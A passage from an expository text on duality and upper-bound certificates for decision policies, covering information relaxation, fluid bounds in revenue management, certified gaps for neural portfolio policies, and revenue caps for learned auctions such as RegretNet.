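$$E[r(\pi,\omega)]\ \le\ E[r(\pi,\omega)-z(\pi,\omega)]\ \le\ E\Big[\max_a\,\big(r(a,\omega)-z(a,\omega)\big)\Big].$$

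The first step holds because subtracting a penalty that averages zero or less can't lower the average reward. The second holds because, in each scenario, the clairvoyant can choose the same actions as the real policy.

Brown and Haugh (2017), in *Information Relaxation Bounds for Infinite Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, set out a standard recipe for such penalties for costs. The penalty uses any estimate $v$ of how much each future situation is worth. After every decision, it charges the value of the situation that follows, minus the value that a person without foresight would have expected at that moment. This difference comes from luck alone, so it averages zero for every policy that acts without foresight.

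If the estimate is exactly right, the ceiling is exact too. Let $V_t(x)$ be the most that a real policy can expect to earn from date $t$ onwards in situation $x$. By definition it is at least $r_t+E[V_{t+1}]$ for any action. The clairvoyant's reward at date $t$, after the charge, is therefore

$$r_t+E[V_{t+1}]-V_{t+1}(x_{t+1})\ \le\ V_t(x_t)-V_{t+1}(x_{t+1}).$$

Summing this over all dates cancels everything except $V_0(x_0)$, the value of the best real policy. This is strong duality for decisions over time. Brown and Smith (2022) point out in *Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* that it is of little direct use, since anyone who knew $V$ would already know the optimum. In practice, researchers build the penalty from an approximation of $V$. Brown and Smith also relate the penalties to ordinary dual prices. In a linear program that chooses among mixtures of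 policies, the penalties are the multipliers on the constraint that no policy may use information from the future.

Seeing the future can also make the calculation easier. Brown and Haugh study a stockroom where today's demand depends on demand in several earlier periods. A real policy must track that history, but once a simulation has revealed all the demands, only the stock level is left to track. Using a penalty built from a simple approximation, they show that a policy looking just one period ahead is nearly optimal. They remark that simple policies are often nearly optimal in this literature, and that the bounds reveal this.

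The clairvoyant's problem must be solved exactly in each scenario, or bounded from above. A heuristic that misses her best plan gives an upper bound that is too low, the same mistake as computing a c-transform over only some of the depots. For problems with a convex structure, *Information relaxations, duality, and convex stochastic dynamic programs* avoids this by using penalties that are linear in the decisions. Each scenario then becomes a deterministic convex problem, which standard solvers can handle.

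How much the penalty matters depends on how valuable foresight is. In *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality*, Balseiro and Brown (2019) study three problems under uncertainty: packing a knapsack, scheduling jobs on parallel machines and searching through a sequence of options. They use penalties on foresight to prove that simple greedy policies approach the optimum in certain large versions of these problems.

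Another way to weaken the clairvoyant is to give her less information. *Improving Thompson Sampling via Information Relaxation for Budgeted Multi-armed Bandits* (Jeong and Min, 2024) considers a player with a limited budget who must learn by trial which of several options pays best. The usual benchmark is someone who knows every option's true average. Jeong and Min replace her with someone who knows only what the player could have learned about each option by spending the whole budget on it. Suppose there are two untested options, each with a success rate equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and enough budget for one attempt. The expected number of successes is 2/3 under the usual benchmark. It is 1/2 for any real player and under Jeong and Min's benchmark, because there are no further attempts in which to use what the first one reveals.

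### Average demand and bid prices

Airlines and hotels often use a simpler upper bound, the fluid bound. It replaces random demand with its average and treats customers as divisible, like a fluid. *Demand Balancing in Primal-Dual Optimization for Blind Network Revenue Management (2024)* calls it a standard result and credits it to Guillermo Gallego and Garrett van Ryzin.

Suppose a seller has 100 seats. Today 100 people will each pay 5. Tomorrow each of another 100 people will independently turn up with probability one half and pay 10. In the fluid version, exactly 50 of them turn up, so the seller keeps 50 seats for them and sells the other 50 today, which earns 250 + 500 = 750.

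No real policy can have a higher expected revenue than the fluid plan. Suppose a policy sells an average of $x$ seats today and $y$ tomorrow. It never sells more than 100 seats in all, so $x+y\le100$, and it can't sell to people who don't come, so $y\le50$. Its expected revenue is $5x+10y$, which the fluid plan maximises under these constraints.

The best real policy also sells 50 seats today, but sometimes fewer than 50 people come tomorrow and sometimes more. Its expected revenue is about 730, or 97% of the ceiling. With one seat and one possible customer tomorrow, the ceiling is 7.5 but the true optimum is 5. When many customers decide independently, demand is predictable and the fluid bound is tight. If a single event determines whether all 100 come tomorrow or none, average demand is still 50 and the ceiling is still 750, but no policy has expected revenue above 500.

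*Revenue Management with Calendar-Aware and Dependent Demands (2024)* develops a fluid upper bound on expected revenue for demands that depend on one another. It also gives the usual reasoning for such bounds, that a policy is satisfactory if its expected revenue is close to the bound. A policy can also be satisfactory without coming close to the bound, as the single-event case shows.

The dual prices of the fluid problem are called bid prices. A seat here has a bid price of 5, because one more seat would earn another 5 today. The bound of 750 follows from the prices alone, since 100 seats at 5 each give 500, and the extra 5 paid by each of the 50 customers expected tomorrow adds 250. Sellers also use bid prices to decide which bookings to accept. They accept a booking if its fare covers the total of the bid prices of the seats it uses.

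This can fail as a decision rule even with perfect prices, though the bound still holds. Today's customers offer exactly 5, so the rule doesn't determine how many to accept. Accepting or refusing all of them earns 500, while limiting today's bookings to 50 earns 730. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Certified-Gap Dual-Price Policies for Real-Time Truckload Bid Acceptance*, describes this kind of tie as a classical weakness of bid prices and notes that sellers usually fix it with booking limits or slightly altered prices.

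### Two policies measured against a ceiling

In *Reinforcement Learning for Continuous-Time Jump Markov Decision Processes*, Meng, Chen and Gao (2026) trained neural networks to set airline fares. Their smaller test has two flights, with 12 and 10 seats, and three itineraries, one of which uses both flights. The networks learn only from simulated sales, without access to the formula that generates demand. The problem is small enough that the researchers could also compute an almost exact optimum.

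| Policy | Average revenue | Below the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Computed optimum | 709.9 | – |
| Learned fares | 693.0 | 2.4% |
| Fixed fares from the fluid solution | 636.5 | 10.3% |
| The same fares with booking limits | 582.8 | 17.9% |

The fluid bound is about 741.5 for the demand they assume. The learned policy is 6.6% below the bound and the optimal policy is 4.3% below it. The learned policy would fail at a 5% tolerance, although its true loss is less than half of that. Booking limits, which helped the seller with 100 seats, do harm here because the fluid solution, rounded down, allots only three to six customers to each itinerary, and limits that small turn away too many.

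The researchers' larger network has about $5.9\times10^{13}$ possible states, so nobody can compute its optimum directly. The learned policy slightly outperformed both fluid policies on this network, even though those policies use the true demand formula. At that size, a ceiling on the optimal value is the only way left to bound the learned policy's remaining loss.

Chandrasekaran, who works for a freight software company, tests a policy that accepts or rejects loads for a fleet of trucks. Accepting a load moves a truck to another city and uses some of its driver's permitted hours. To compute an upper bound on the fleet's profit, we set a price for each load and find each truck's most profitable sequence of loads after subtracting the prices, with the whole day's offers known in advance. The sum of these profits and all the load prices is an upper bound for any non-negative prices, because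 the sequences considered for each truck include the one it follows in any actual schedule.

Chandrasekaran also uses the prices to decide which loads to accept. One version of the rule mistakenly charged twice for the time a truck would be busy, and earned only 14% to 17% as much as a slow but strong policy that simulates possible futures before every decision. The corrected rule earned 90% to 95% as much, and the ceiling was equally valid for both rules.

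That ceiling guarantees only that the corrected policy reaches about 57% to 64% of the optimum. The slow policy takes roughly a thousand times longer per decision, and its certificates are just 3 to 6 percentage points higher. Chandrasekaran concludes that most of the gap comes from the looseness of the bound. That is plausible, because the bound includes no penalty for foresight and ignores some effects of trucks being indivisible. But the comparison doesn't prove it. The slow policy looks only a limited distance ahead, and the corrected policy beat it by 17% in a test with 35 trucks, so the slow policy's earnings are a poor guide to the optimum. Settling the question would take a tighter bound or a much better policy.

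### A portfolio policy and its price ceiling

In *From Value Bounds to Policy-Distance and Active-Face Certificates*, Huh (2026) freezes the weights of a neural network that manages an investment portfolio. Huh then examines how far the network's decisions are from the best ones, as well as how much value it loses.

In the main experiments, the investor rebalances at 30 dates over a year, dividing her wealth between cash and one or two risky assets whose expected returns vary over time. She can't sell assets she doesn't own, and with two risky assets she can't borrow either. She aims to maximise her average utility, or satisfaction, given by $U(x)=\tfrac12(1-1/x^2)$, where $x$ is her final wealth. Starting from 1, halving her wealth lowers her utility four times as much as doubling it raises it.

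Write $J$ for the network's average utility, $V^*$ for the best that any permitted policy could achieve, and $D$ for a dual ceiling. Then

$$J\le V^*\le D,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V^*-J\le D-J.$$

The ceiling comes from an artificial market that has no limits on borrowing or selling. In place of these limits, cash pays a bonus $\xi$ on top of its real return, and each asset $i$ pays a bonus $\nu_i$. If no bonus is negative, every permitted portfolio earns at least as much in this market as in the real one, so an investor who can hold any portfolio there can do at least as well as $V^*$. The bonuses are the dual prices of the limits, and they must be nonnegative to be valid.

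A second neural network produces the prices. In the two-asset experiment, it outputs the difference between each asset's bonus and the bonus for cash, and a formula turns any such output into valid bonuses. Suppose it outputs −2 percentage points for the first asset and +1 for the second. The formula gives cash a bonus of 2 points, the smallest that keeps both assets' bonuses from being negative. The first asset then gets 0 and the second gets 3. Like the c-transform, this step keeps the upper bound valid even if the network is badly trained, although the bound may then be looser.

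The bonuses also show where the certificate is loose. A portfolio with 60% in the first asset, 30% in the second and 10% in cash would collect 0.3 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 points a year in bonuses that don't exist in the real market. These earnings correspond to shipping along a route with slack. In the two-asset tests, they accounted for about 60% of the gap $D-J$. The rest came from differences between the network's final wealth and the final wealth an investor would choose in the artificial market.

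To calculate the ceiling, Huh gives each possible future a price $H$ for one unit of final wealth. A one-step example shows how this works. Suppose an asset will either double or halve in value, with equal probability, and cash earns nothing. Set $H$ to 2/3 if the asset doubles and 4/3 if it halves. An investor who starts with 1 and puts a share $s$ into the asset ends with $1+s$ or $1-s/2$, and the average cost of that outcome at these prices is

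$$\tfrac12\Big[\tfrac23(1+s)+\tfrac43\big(1-\tfrac s2\big)\Big]=1.$$

Every portfolio costs exactly what she has. If she could instead buy final wealth directly at the same prices with a budget of 1, her best purchase would be 1.16 units if the asset doubles and 0.92 if it halves, for an average utility of about 0.019. No portfolio can do better. A policy that puts 30% into the asset averages about 0.006, so its loss is at most 0.013. In this example, a portfolio can reach the limit, because putting 16% into the asset produces the same final wealth as the purchase.

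In general, with starting wealth $x_0$ and any positive number $y$, the ceiling is

$$D=E\Big[\max_x\,\big(U(x)-yHx\big)\Big]+y\,x_0.$$

This is an information relaxation, in which a clairvoyant sees the future, picks any final wealth $x$, and incurs a penalty of $y(Hx-x_0)$. Under valid prices, no permitted policy's final wealth costs more than $x_0$ on average, so the average penalty for a permitted policy is never positive.

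### Simulation error

For the clinics, the auditor could calculate the bound exactly. Here, $D$ and $J$ are averages over infinitely many possible futures, and she can only estimate them by simulation. An unlucky sample may make the estimated ceiling too low.

She can allow for this by adding a margin. If she simulates $N$ independent futures and the quantity she is averaging has sample mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then $m+1.645\,s/\sqrt N$ will be at least the true average in about 95% of repetitions, if $N$ is large. She must use new futures for this, because if she tunes the prices on the same futures that she later averages, she will favour prices that happen to look good on them, and the ceiling will tend to be too low. Huh therefore trains the prices on one set of simulations, sets $y$ on another, and computes the certificate on a third.

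A good policy makes the margin harder to control, because the gap may be much smaller than the noise. In a test with five assets and a known solution, the average gap was 0.0000065. Estimating $D$ and $J$ separately from 262,144 simulations gave a standard error of 0.000085, thirteen times the gap. Using the same simulated futures for both didn't help, and produced a negative estimate of the gap, although the true average can't be negative.

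To remedy this, Huh subtracts the part of each simulated result that reflects only whether the priced wealth rose or fell by luck at each date, since that part is known to average zero. The remainder is never negative on any path and still averages $D-J$. The standard error fell to 0.000000006, and separate estimates would have needed about 200 million times as many simulations to match that precision. Similarly, in the trader's example, the right penalty changes the clairvoyant's result from sometimes 10 and sometimes 5 to 5 in every scenario, so a single simulation is enough.

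The improvement is smaller when a network must learn the prices. The margins rely on the normal approximation for large samples. In 240 repeated checks on the five-asset problem, the 95% limit covered the reference gap 228 times, or 95% of the time.

### From lost value to distance

Two policies can both achieve nearly optimal value and still make very different decisions. For example, selling today and waiting can both be optimal for a trader, so an auditor cannot tell from a value gap of zero which of the two a policy chooses.

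The gap does limit the distance between decisions if value falls away steeply enough on every side of the optimum. Suppose that choosing a portfolio at distance $d$ from the best one costs at least $Cd^2$. If the certified loss is at most $R$, then

$$Cd^2\le R,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d\le\sqrt{R/C}.$$

In Huh's one-asset experiment, $C$ was about 0.04. One run had a certified loss of 0.0001, which puts the network's holdings within 0.05 of the optimal ones, or five percentage points of wealth. Because of the square root, shrinking this distance tenfold requires a loss limit a hundred times smaller. Huh proves that no method using only the value gap can improve on this rate.

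The constant $C$ also needs a proven lower bound, because overestimating it would understate the distance. Huh derives one from the model and the learned prices. For each run, the program picks 96 situations that the policy reached and simulates 16,384 continuations from each. The resulting distance is an average weighted towards situations the policy often visits, so it is weak evidence of what the network would do in a rare market crash.

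The same prices can be used to test whether a holding of exactly zero is a good decision or a by-product of a network that can't output negative numbers. The program slightly relaxes the ban on short selling at one date and searches for a policy that takes advantage of the change. If that policy beats the ceiling for the original problem, the ban must have constrained the optimal investor, so her best permitted holding is zero. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive. In the one-asset tests, this method confirmed 64 of 290 genuine zeros and wrongly confirmed none of the 670 other cases.

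### Learned prices as the bottleneck

Huh checked the certified distances by solving the test problems separately with dynamic programming or a convex solver, and looked at those solutions only after the certificates were complete. Huh developed the one-asset procedure on three training runs and then applied it unchanged to seven new ones. Distance in the table is the difference in the share of wealth invested when there is one asset, and the annual volatility of the difference between the two portfolios when there are several.

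| Test | Runs | Certified distance (mean) | Actual distance (mean) | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 asset, learned prices | 10 | 0.050 | 0.017 | 3.8 |
| 2 assets, learned prices | 5 | 0.013 | 0.003 | 4.0 |
| 20 assets, solver's prices | 5 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 1.01 |
| 50 assets, solver's prices | 5 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 1.01 |
| 20 assets, learned prices | 1 | 0.116 | 0.004 | 28.5 |
| 50 assets, learned prices | 1 | 0.151 | 0.003 | 44.8 |

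The certified distance from the optimum was at least as large as the actual distance in every run. In the one-asset tests, six of the ten policies passed at a tolerance of 0.05. Nine were actually within 0.05 of the optimum, so three good policies were rejected. The tenth was 0.060 from the optimum and had a certified distance of 0.098, so it failed at tolerances of both 0.05 and 0.075.

In the runs with 20 and 50 assets, the certificate was loose because of the learned prices. The certified distance was almost exactly right when a convex solver supplied the prices, even with 50 assets. It was still correct, but 28 to 45 times too wide, when a network learned prices that varied with market conditions. Both policies were excellent, but an auditor with a tolerance of 0.10 would have rejected them because their prices were poor.

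Only one run of each size used learned prices, and its market differed from the one in the solver's tests, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the other parts of the certificate worked well in those runs, which supports Huh's diagnosis that the prices are the bottleneck. If that diagnosis is right, vendors have good reason to put as much effort into training the prices as into training the policy.

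These tests also had to be easy enough to solve by other means. Training and certifying a one-asset policy took about 19 minutes, while dynamic programming found the optimum in less than a second. The method would be worth its computing time on problems that other methods can't solve, but tight prices are hardest to learn on those problems.

### Why the certificate stops at the simulator

The clinics' prices stayed valid when stocks and orders changed, but a penalty for foresight is valid only if it averages zero, which depends on the probabilities.

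Suppose tomorrow's price will be 10 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5, but the trader's auditor doesn't know this and still charges the price minus 5 for waiting. The clairvoyant nets 5 in every scenario, so the calculated ceiling remains 5. But a real trader who waits now earns 8 on average, so the ceiling is wrong. A policy that sells today would be certified as optimal even though it earns 3 less on average than waiting. Simulating more futures with the old probabilities would make the auditor more confident in the wrong ceiling.

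Huh's guarantee similarly assumes the simulator's returns, volatilities and correlations. If real returns follow another pattern, a permitted portfolio may cost more than $x_0$ at the learned prices and exceed the ceiling. The guarantee also compares the network only with policies that trade on the simulator's 30 dates, and an investor who can trade every hour might do better than the best of them.

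## Allocation with private information: learned auctions

The auditor in the clinic example could check that a plan was feasible by adding up five totals, because the stocks and orders were on record. In an auction, the seller doesn't know what the goods are worth to the buyers and has to ask them. A buyer who expects to pay more after reporting a high value may report a low one, and the policy will then allocate the goods based on false information.

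Suppose a seller has one good, and a single buyer's value for it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Under the seller's policy, the buyer always gets the good and pays 90% of the value she reports. On test cases with honest reports, the policy earns 0.45 on average. But a self-interested buyer would report 0 and pay nothing. A fixed price of 0.5 gives her no reason to lie. She buys half the time, so the seller earns 0.25 on average.

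### Why truthfulness belongs to the whole policy

A policy is truthful, or strategyproof, if no buyer can ever do better by misreporting. Write $x$ for a buyer's values for the goods, $P(x)$ for the probabilities of receiving each good if she reports $x$, and $T(x)$ for her payment. The incentive constraints are

$$x\cdot P(x)-T(x)\ \ge\ x\cdot P(x')-T(x')\quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } x'.$$

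The left side is her utility from an honest report, and the right side is her utility from claiming $x'$. The left side must also be at least zero, or she would not take part in the auction.

Each constraint compares the policy's responses to two different reports. Suppose a buyer reports her true value of 0.8, receives the good and pays 0.5. She had no reason to lie if everyone who reports at least 0.5 pays 0.5, but she did if buyers who report 0.6 get the good for only 0.3. The auditor sees the same sale in both cases, so he can't establish that it was feasible without knowing how the policy would have treated every other report.

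There are also too many constraints to check one by one. If two bidders each have 50 possible values for each of two goods, there are about 31 billion constraints. With continuous values, there are infinitely many.

### A transport plan that caps revenue

Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, reduce all these constraints to conditions on one function. They consider a seller with several goods and one buyer, whose value for a bundle is the sum of her values for the goods in it. Let $u(x)$ be her utility when her values are $x$ and she reports them honestly. In a truthful policy, $u(x)$ is the highest value of $x\cdot P(x')-T(x')$ over all possible reports $x'$. Each of these expressions is linear in $x$, and its slopes are probabilities. So $u$ is convex, never falls when a value rises, and never rises by more than the value does. Conversely,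 any non-negative function with these properties comes from a truthful policy whose allocation probabilities are the function's slopes.

Revenue is the value of what the buyer receives minus her utility. For the single good, this is the average of $x\,u'(x)-u(x)$, and integration by parts turns it into

$$u(0)+u(1)-2\int_0^1 u(x)\,dx.$$

The term $u(0)$ is zero under the best policies and is there to balance the weights. Revenue is therefore a weighted total of $u$, with a weight of +1 at 0, +1 at 1 and −2 spread evenly between them. Several goods give a similar set of weights, $\mu$, which also adds up to zero. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that

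$$\max_u\int u\,d\mu\;=\;\min_{\gamma:\ \gamma_1-\gamma_2\,\succeq_{\text{cvx}}\,\mu}\ \int\|x-y\|_1\,d\gamma(x,y).$$

On the left, $u$ ranges over the truthful policies. On the right, $\gamma$ is a transport plan that carries positive weight to cover negative weight, with marginals $\gamma_1$ at the origins and $\gamma_2$ at the destinations. The transport cost of moving a unit from $x$ to $y$ is the sum of the changes in the values of the goods. The condition under the minimum requires $\int u\,d(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)$ to be at least $\int u\,d\mu$ for every nondecreasing convex function $u$. This lets the planner move positive weight to higher values, or spread it out around its average, at no transport cost.

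Weak duality again takes one line:

$$\int u\,d\mu\ \le\ \int u\,d(\gamma_1-\gamma_2)=\int\big(u(x)-u(y)\big)\,d\gamma\ \le\ \int\|x-y\|_1\,d\gamma.$$

The last step holds because $u$ never rises faster than the buyer's values.

This reverses the roles in the clinic example, where the transport plan was the decision and the prices were the certificate. Here the seller chooses $u$, and as with Kantorovich's potential, the difference in $u$ between two points can't exceed the cost of moving between them. The certificate is a transport plan, and every feasible plan gives an upper bound on revenue.

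For the single good, the weight at 1 can move left to cover the negative weight between 0.5 and 1. It moves an average distance of 0.25, which adds 0.25 to the upper bound on revenue. The weight at 0 covers the rest and adds nothing, because it moves only to higher values. No truthful policy can therefore earn more than 0.25. The fixed price of 0.5 earns that much, so it is optimal.

### A certificate for two goods

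With two goods, if the buyer's values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the pairs of values form a square, with the first value on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. The weights are +1 at the bottom-left corner, +1 along each of the right and top edges, and −3 over the whole square. Daskalakis and colleagues use their duality to confirm that the price list Manelli and Vincent found earlier is optimal. It charges 2/3 for either good alone and $(4-\sqrt2)/3$, or about 0.862, for both. Its expected revenue is about 0.549.

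An auditor who doesn't know this result can still cap the revenue with a simple plan.

| Weight | From | To | Average distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right edge | Right third of the square | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| 2/3 | Left two-thirds of the top edge | Area directly below, down to a height of 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/9 |
| 1/3 | Rest of the top edge | Central square, with both values between 1/3 and 2/3 | 5/6 | 5/18 |
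| 1 | Bottom-left corner | Everything still uncovered | Free | 0 |

The total is 5/9, or about 0.556, so no truthful policy can earn more. If the seller offers only the pair, at a price of 0.816, she earns about 0.544. The auditor can certify that this is at least 97.9% of the optimum without knowing the optimum. Selling each good separately at 0.5 earns 0.5, which the auditor can certify as at least 90% of the optimum.

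The upper bound on revenue is about 0.006 too high. Part of the excess comes from weight the plan moves to buyers who value each good at about 0.35 and buy nothing under the best price list. Complementary slackness requires that, in an exact certificate, weight incurs a transport cost for a good only when it passes through buyers who are certain to receive that good.

Kash and Frongillo, in *Optimal Auctions with Restricted Allocations*, extend the theorem to sellers who may offer only certain allocations, such as at most one good per buyer. They note that weak duality alone is enough for practical use. Finding a good plan is harder. *A Tale of Two Monopolies* (2025) points out that to find the optimal policy, a seller must first guess a suitable rearrangement of the weights and then solve a transport problem. Both steps involve many dimensions, and neither has a general method.

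### RegretNet

In *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to design auctions. Their system, RegretNet, has an allocation network that takes the bids and outputs the probability that each bidder receives each good. For each good, these probabilities and the probability of leaving it unsold add up to 1. A payment network outputs a fraction between 0 and 1 for each bidder, and she pays that fraction of her allocation's expected value, as calculated from her bid. The design therefore rules out selling a good twice or charging an honest bidder more than her expected value, but a bidder may still gain by misreporting her values.

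Training discourages lies through a measure called regret. Let $v_i$ be bidder $i$'s true values, $v_{-i}$ the other bidders' values, and $u_i(v_i;b)$ her utility when the bids are $b$. Her regret is

$$\text{rgt}_i=E\Big[\max_{v_i'}\,u_i\big(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})\big)-u_i\big(v_i;(v_i,v_{-i})\big)\Big],$$

the average gain from the best possible lie when the others are honest. The auction is truthful if every bidder's regret is zero. Training maximises revenue minus a penalty for regret, and the penalty grows for as long as regret persists. To estimate regret, the program has to search for profitable lies. In the final tests, it took 2,000 gradient steps from each of 1,000 random starting points.

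Dütting and colleagues compared RegretNet with known optima for one buyer and two goods. The measured regret was below 0.001 in every case.

| Buyer's values | Optimal revenue | RegretNet's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Both from 0 to 1 | 0.550 | 0.554 |
| One from 4 to 16, the other from 4 to 7 | 9.781 | 9.734 |
| Spread evenly over a triangle | 0.388 | 0.392 |
| Both from 0 to 1, buyer wants only one good | 0.384 | 0.384 |
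| Both from 2 to 3, buyer wants only one good | 2.137 | 2.137 |

Two of the five revenues exceed the optimum, which is impossible for a truthful auction. Dütting and colleagues attribute this to the small remaining regret. Sampling error could also explain it, because they estimated revenue from 10,000 simulated cases. In the first row, revenue under the best price list has a standard deviation of about 0.39 per buyer, so the average of 10,000 cases has a standard error of about 0.004, which is as large as the excess.

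They also tried solving a problem with two bidders and three goods as a linear program, rounding each value to one of five levels. The program had about four million constraints and took 69 hours to solve. The resulting auction appeared to earn 1.53, compared with 1.291 for RegretNet, but rounding the bids had caused it to violate the constraints. Its regret was 0.019, and some bidders paid more than their goods were worth to them.

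Low measured regret doesn't prove that an auction is truthful. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, note that a numerical search can only underestimate regret, since it may miss the best lie. Suppose a vendor's policy charges 0.5 for the single good but gives it away to anyone who reports exactly 0.712345678912. Random guesses will almost certainly miss this number, and gradients don't point toward it because the buyer's utility is flat on both sides. The policy would earn nothing once buyers learned the number, but checking its revenue against the cap doesn't reveal this either, because it earns 0.25 on honest reports, which is within the cap.

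Kong and colleagues look inside a trained auction network for features that affect revenue, allocation and the incentive to lie. They present this as a complement to formal certification.

### When revenue beats a valid cap

Every truthful auction that respects supply and participation has expected revenue at or below the cap, so an auction that earns more in expectation must violate one of these three constraints. Similarly, the clinic plan that cost 270, below the lower bound of 420, violated a constraint by leaving Z without medicine. RegretNet's design guarantees supply and participation, so if its auction's expected revenue exceeds a valid cap, the auction can't be truthful.

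*Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (Jiang, Parkes and Wang, 2026) uses a neural network to compute such caps for several bidders. It puts the possible values on a grid and attaches a multiplier $\lambda(v,v')$ to the constraint that a bidder with values $v$ gains nothing by claiming $v'$. The multipliers can be treated as flows between grid points. At each $v$, the outflow must equal the inflow plus the probability of $v$, or the cap becomes infinite. The network therefore outputs only the proportions in which the flow divides at each point, including a share that leaves the system. Solving a linear system then gives flows that balance up to rounding error. As with a c-transform, poor training can make the cap loose but not invalid.

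The flows reduce the value of each possible sale, because a low price for one type of bidder tempts others to imitate her. If $f(v)$ is the probability of $v$, the adjusted value for a single good and buyer is

$$\Phi(v)=v-\frac1{f(v)}\sum_{v'}\lambda(v',v)\,(v'-v).$$

The cap is the average of $\Phi$, counting negative values as zero. With several bidders, it uses the highest $\Phi$ for each good.

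In the single-good example, we can round the buyer's value up to 0.5 or 1, so that each has probability ½. If the flow of ½ from 1 goes to 0.5 and leaves from there, the adjusted value at 1 stays at 1, while the adjusted value at 0.5 falls by (1/½) × ½ × ½ = 0.5 to zero. This gives a cap of 0.5 for the rounded problem. Jiang and colleagues prove that, for uniform values, one can then subtract the amount of rounding from each adjusted value. The adjusted values in the upper half now average 0.75 and the lower half contributes nothing, so the cap for the original problem is 0.375.

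That cap is above the true optimum of 0.25, but low enough to show that the policy's apparent revenue of 0.45 is false. If the flows instead left the system directly, the cap would be 0.5, the buyer's average value, which is valid but too high to rule out 0.45.

The next table compares Jiang and colleagues' caps with the revenue of RegretNet and GemNet, an earlier system of theirs that enforces truthfulness exactly. All bidders' values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. RegretNet's figure in the first row is from the original tests.

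| Problem | GemNet | RegretNet | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 buyer, 2 goods | – | 0.554 | 0.552 |
| 2 bidders, 2 goods | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| 3 bidders, 2 goods | 1.079 | 1.111 | 1.120 |

With two bidders, RegretNet exceeds the cap by 0.016. That would be about four standard errors in a test of 10,000 cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation. GemNet is truthful and within 1.8% of the cap, so GemNet and the cap together give the seller a usable auction and a proof that it is near-optimal.

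The multipliers also give a lower bound on the violation. Revenue minus the weighted sum of the bidders' gains from lying can't exceed the cap, where each gain is weighted by its multiplier $\lambda$. For RegretNet, the weighted sum must therefore be at least 0.016. The measured regret was only 0.001. The two figures are compatible because the multipliers can add up to much more than 1, but the search may also have missed some better lies.

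The result depends on the training run and the grid. In their original tests, Dütting and colleagues reported revenue of 0.878 for the same two-bidder problem, which is below the cap. RegretNet's revenue of 0.908 exceeded the cap computed with 50 levels per good, but not the cap of 0.912 computed with 25. With three bidders, RegretNet's revenue stayed below the cap even though its measured regret was twice as high, at 0.002.

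Jiang and colleagues' caps apply to auctions in which bidding honestly is best whatever the other bidders do. An auction in which honesty is best only on average over the others' bids may earn more without contradicting the caps. For values that aren't uniformly distributed, their method needs an extra correction, which is large on coarse grids. For one such distribution, they report caps of 0.588 for two bidders and 0.760 for three without the correction, so these caps are proven only for the rounded problems. All the caps also assume that the seller knows the distribution of values.

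### Enforcing truthfulness exactly

A simple way to guarantee truthfulness is to let the buyer choose from a menu. If her own bid can't change the menu and she always gets the option she likes best, lying can't help her. *BundleFlow* (2025) uses this principle to sell bundles of many goods to one buyer. With several bidders, each can have a menu that depends on the others' bids, but two bidders may then choose the same good. GemNet prevents this by adjusting the prices with an integer program at each point of a grid, and *BundleFlow* leaves reducing the computation for this step to future work. A menu guarantees only truthfulness, so the seller still needs an upper bound on revenue to judge how well the auction does.

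For a single good, an auction is truthful if raising a winning bid never makes it lose and the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. In *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026) train very small networks to choose the winner, then use integer programming to search for any bid increase that makes a winner lose. If the search proves that none exists, the auction is truthful. Otherwise, they retrain the network on the failures. As a last resort, they compute the highest bid at which the winner would have lost and charge her at least that much.

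They also compute an upper bound on revenue. For every combination of bids, they give the good to whoever adds most to expected revenue, ignoring the rule that a winning bidder must still win after bidding more. This gives an upper bound because dropping a constraint cannot lower the optimum. Their truthful auctions fell short of this bound by an average of 0.26% with two bidders and 0.87% with five. When they applied their verification to RegretNet with two bidders, its average shortfall was 2.7%.

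Their results also show how easily noise can be mistaken for a broken constraint. On one distribution, their auction earned 0.4368, above the cap of 0.4353, even though they had proved the auction truthful. They attribute the excess to simulation error, because they estimated these revenues by random sampling. Before inferring a violation from revenue above the cap, one should allow for such errors in both numbers.

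Dehghan, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation*, build the same rule into a policy that accepts or rejects computing jobs and similar tasks as they arrive. A higher reported value can't make their network reject a task it would otherwise accept, and a longer reported duration or greater resource needs can't make it accept a task it would otherwise reject. The owner of an accepted task pays the lowest value that the network would have accepted. If that value is 5, an owner whose task is worth 8 pays 5 whether she reports 8 or 20. This guarantee holds for any weights, so it doesn't need to be checked again after retraining, whereas Guo and colleagues have to verify each new network.

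Dehghan and colleagues compare the total value of completed tasks with an upper bound from a linear program that knows all the arrivals in advance. In a test designed to be hard for linear rules, the network reached 97.8% of the bound, compared with 93.8% for a linear learner and 89.0% for accepting tasks in order of arrival. The policy is truthful by construction and its value has a valid upper bound, although that bound assumes foresight the policy doesn't have.

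These methods all rely on payments. A clinic that expects a cut in its supply may inflate its order, and the health agency can't use prices to discourage this because it doesn't charge its clinics. *Regularized Proportional Fairness Mechanism for Resource Allocation Without Money* (Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of problem, measuring welfare by the product of everyone's utilities. In its example with two people and two resources, maximising welfare from the reported preferences lets one person gain up to 17% by lying. The best-known truthful alternative withholds part of the resources and guarantees each person only $1/e$, or about 37%, of what she would otherwise receive.

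Zeng and colleagues train a network to trade off welfare against the gain from lying. They estimate that gain by numerical search, so a low estimate has the same weakness as RegretNet's measured regret. The maximum welfare under honest reports is a valid upper bound on the policy's welfare, and a standard convex program can compute it. But they cite an earlier theorem that rules out combining maximum welfare with exact truthfulness when there are no payments, so even the best truthful policy would fall short of this bound.

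## Indivisible goods and other problems with a permanent gap

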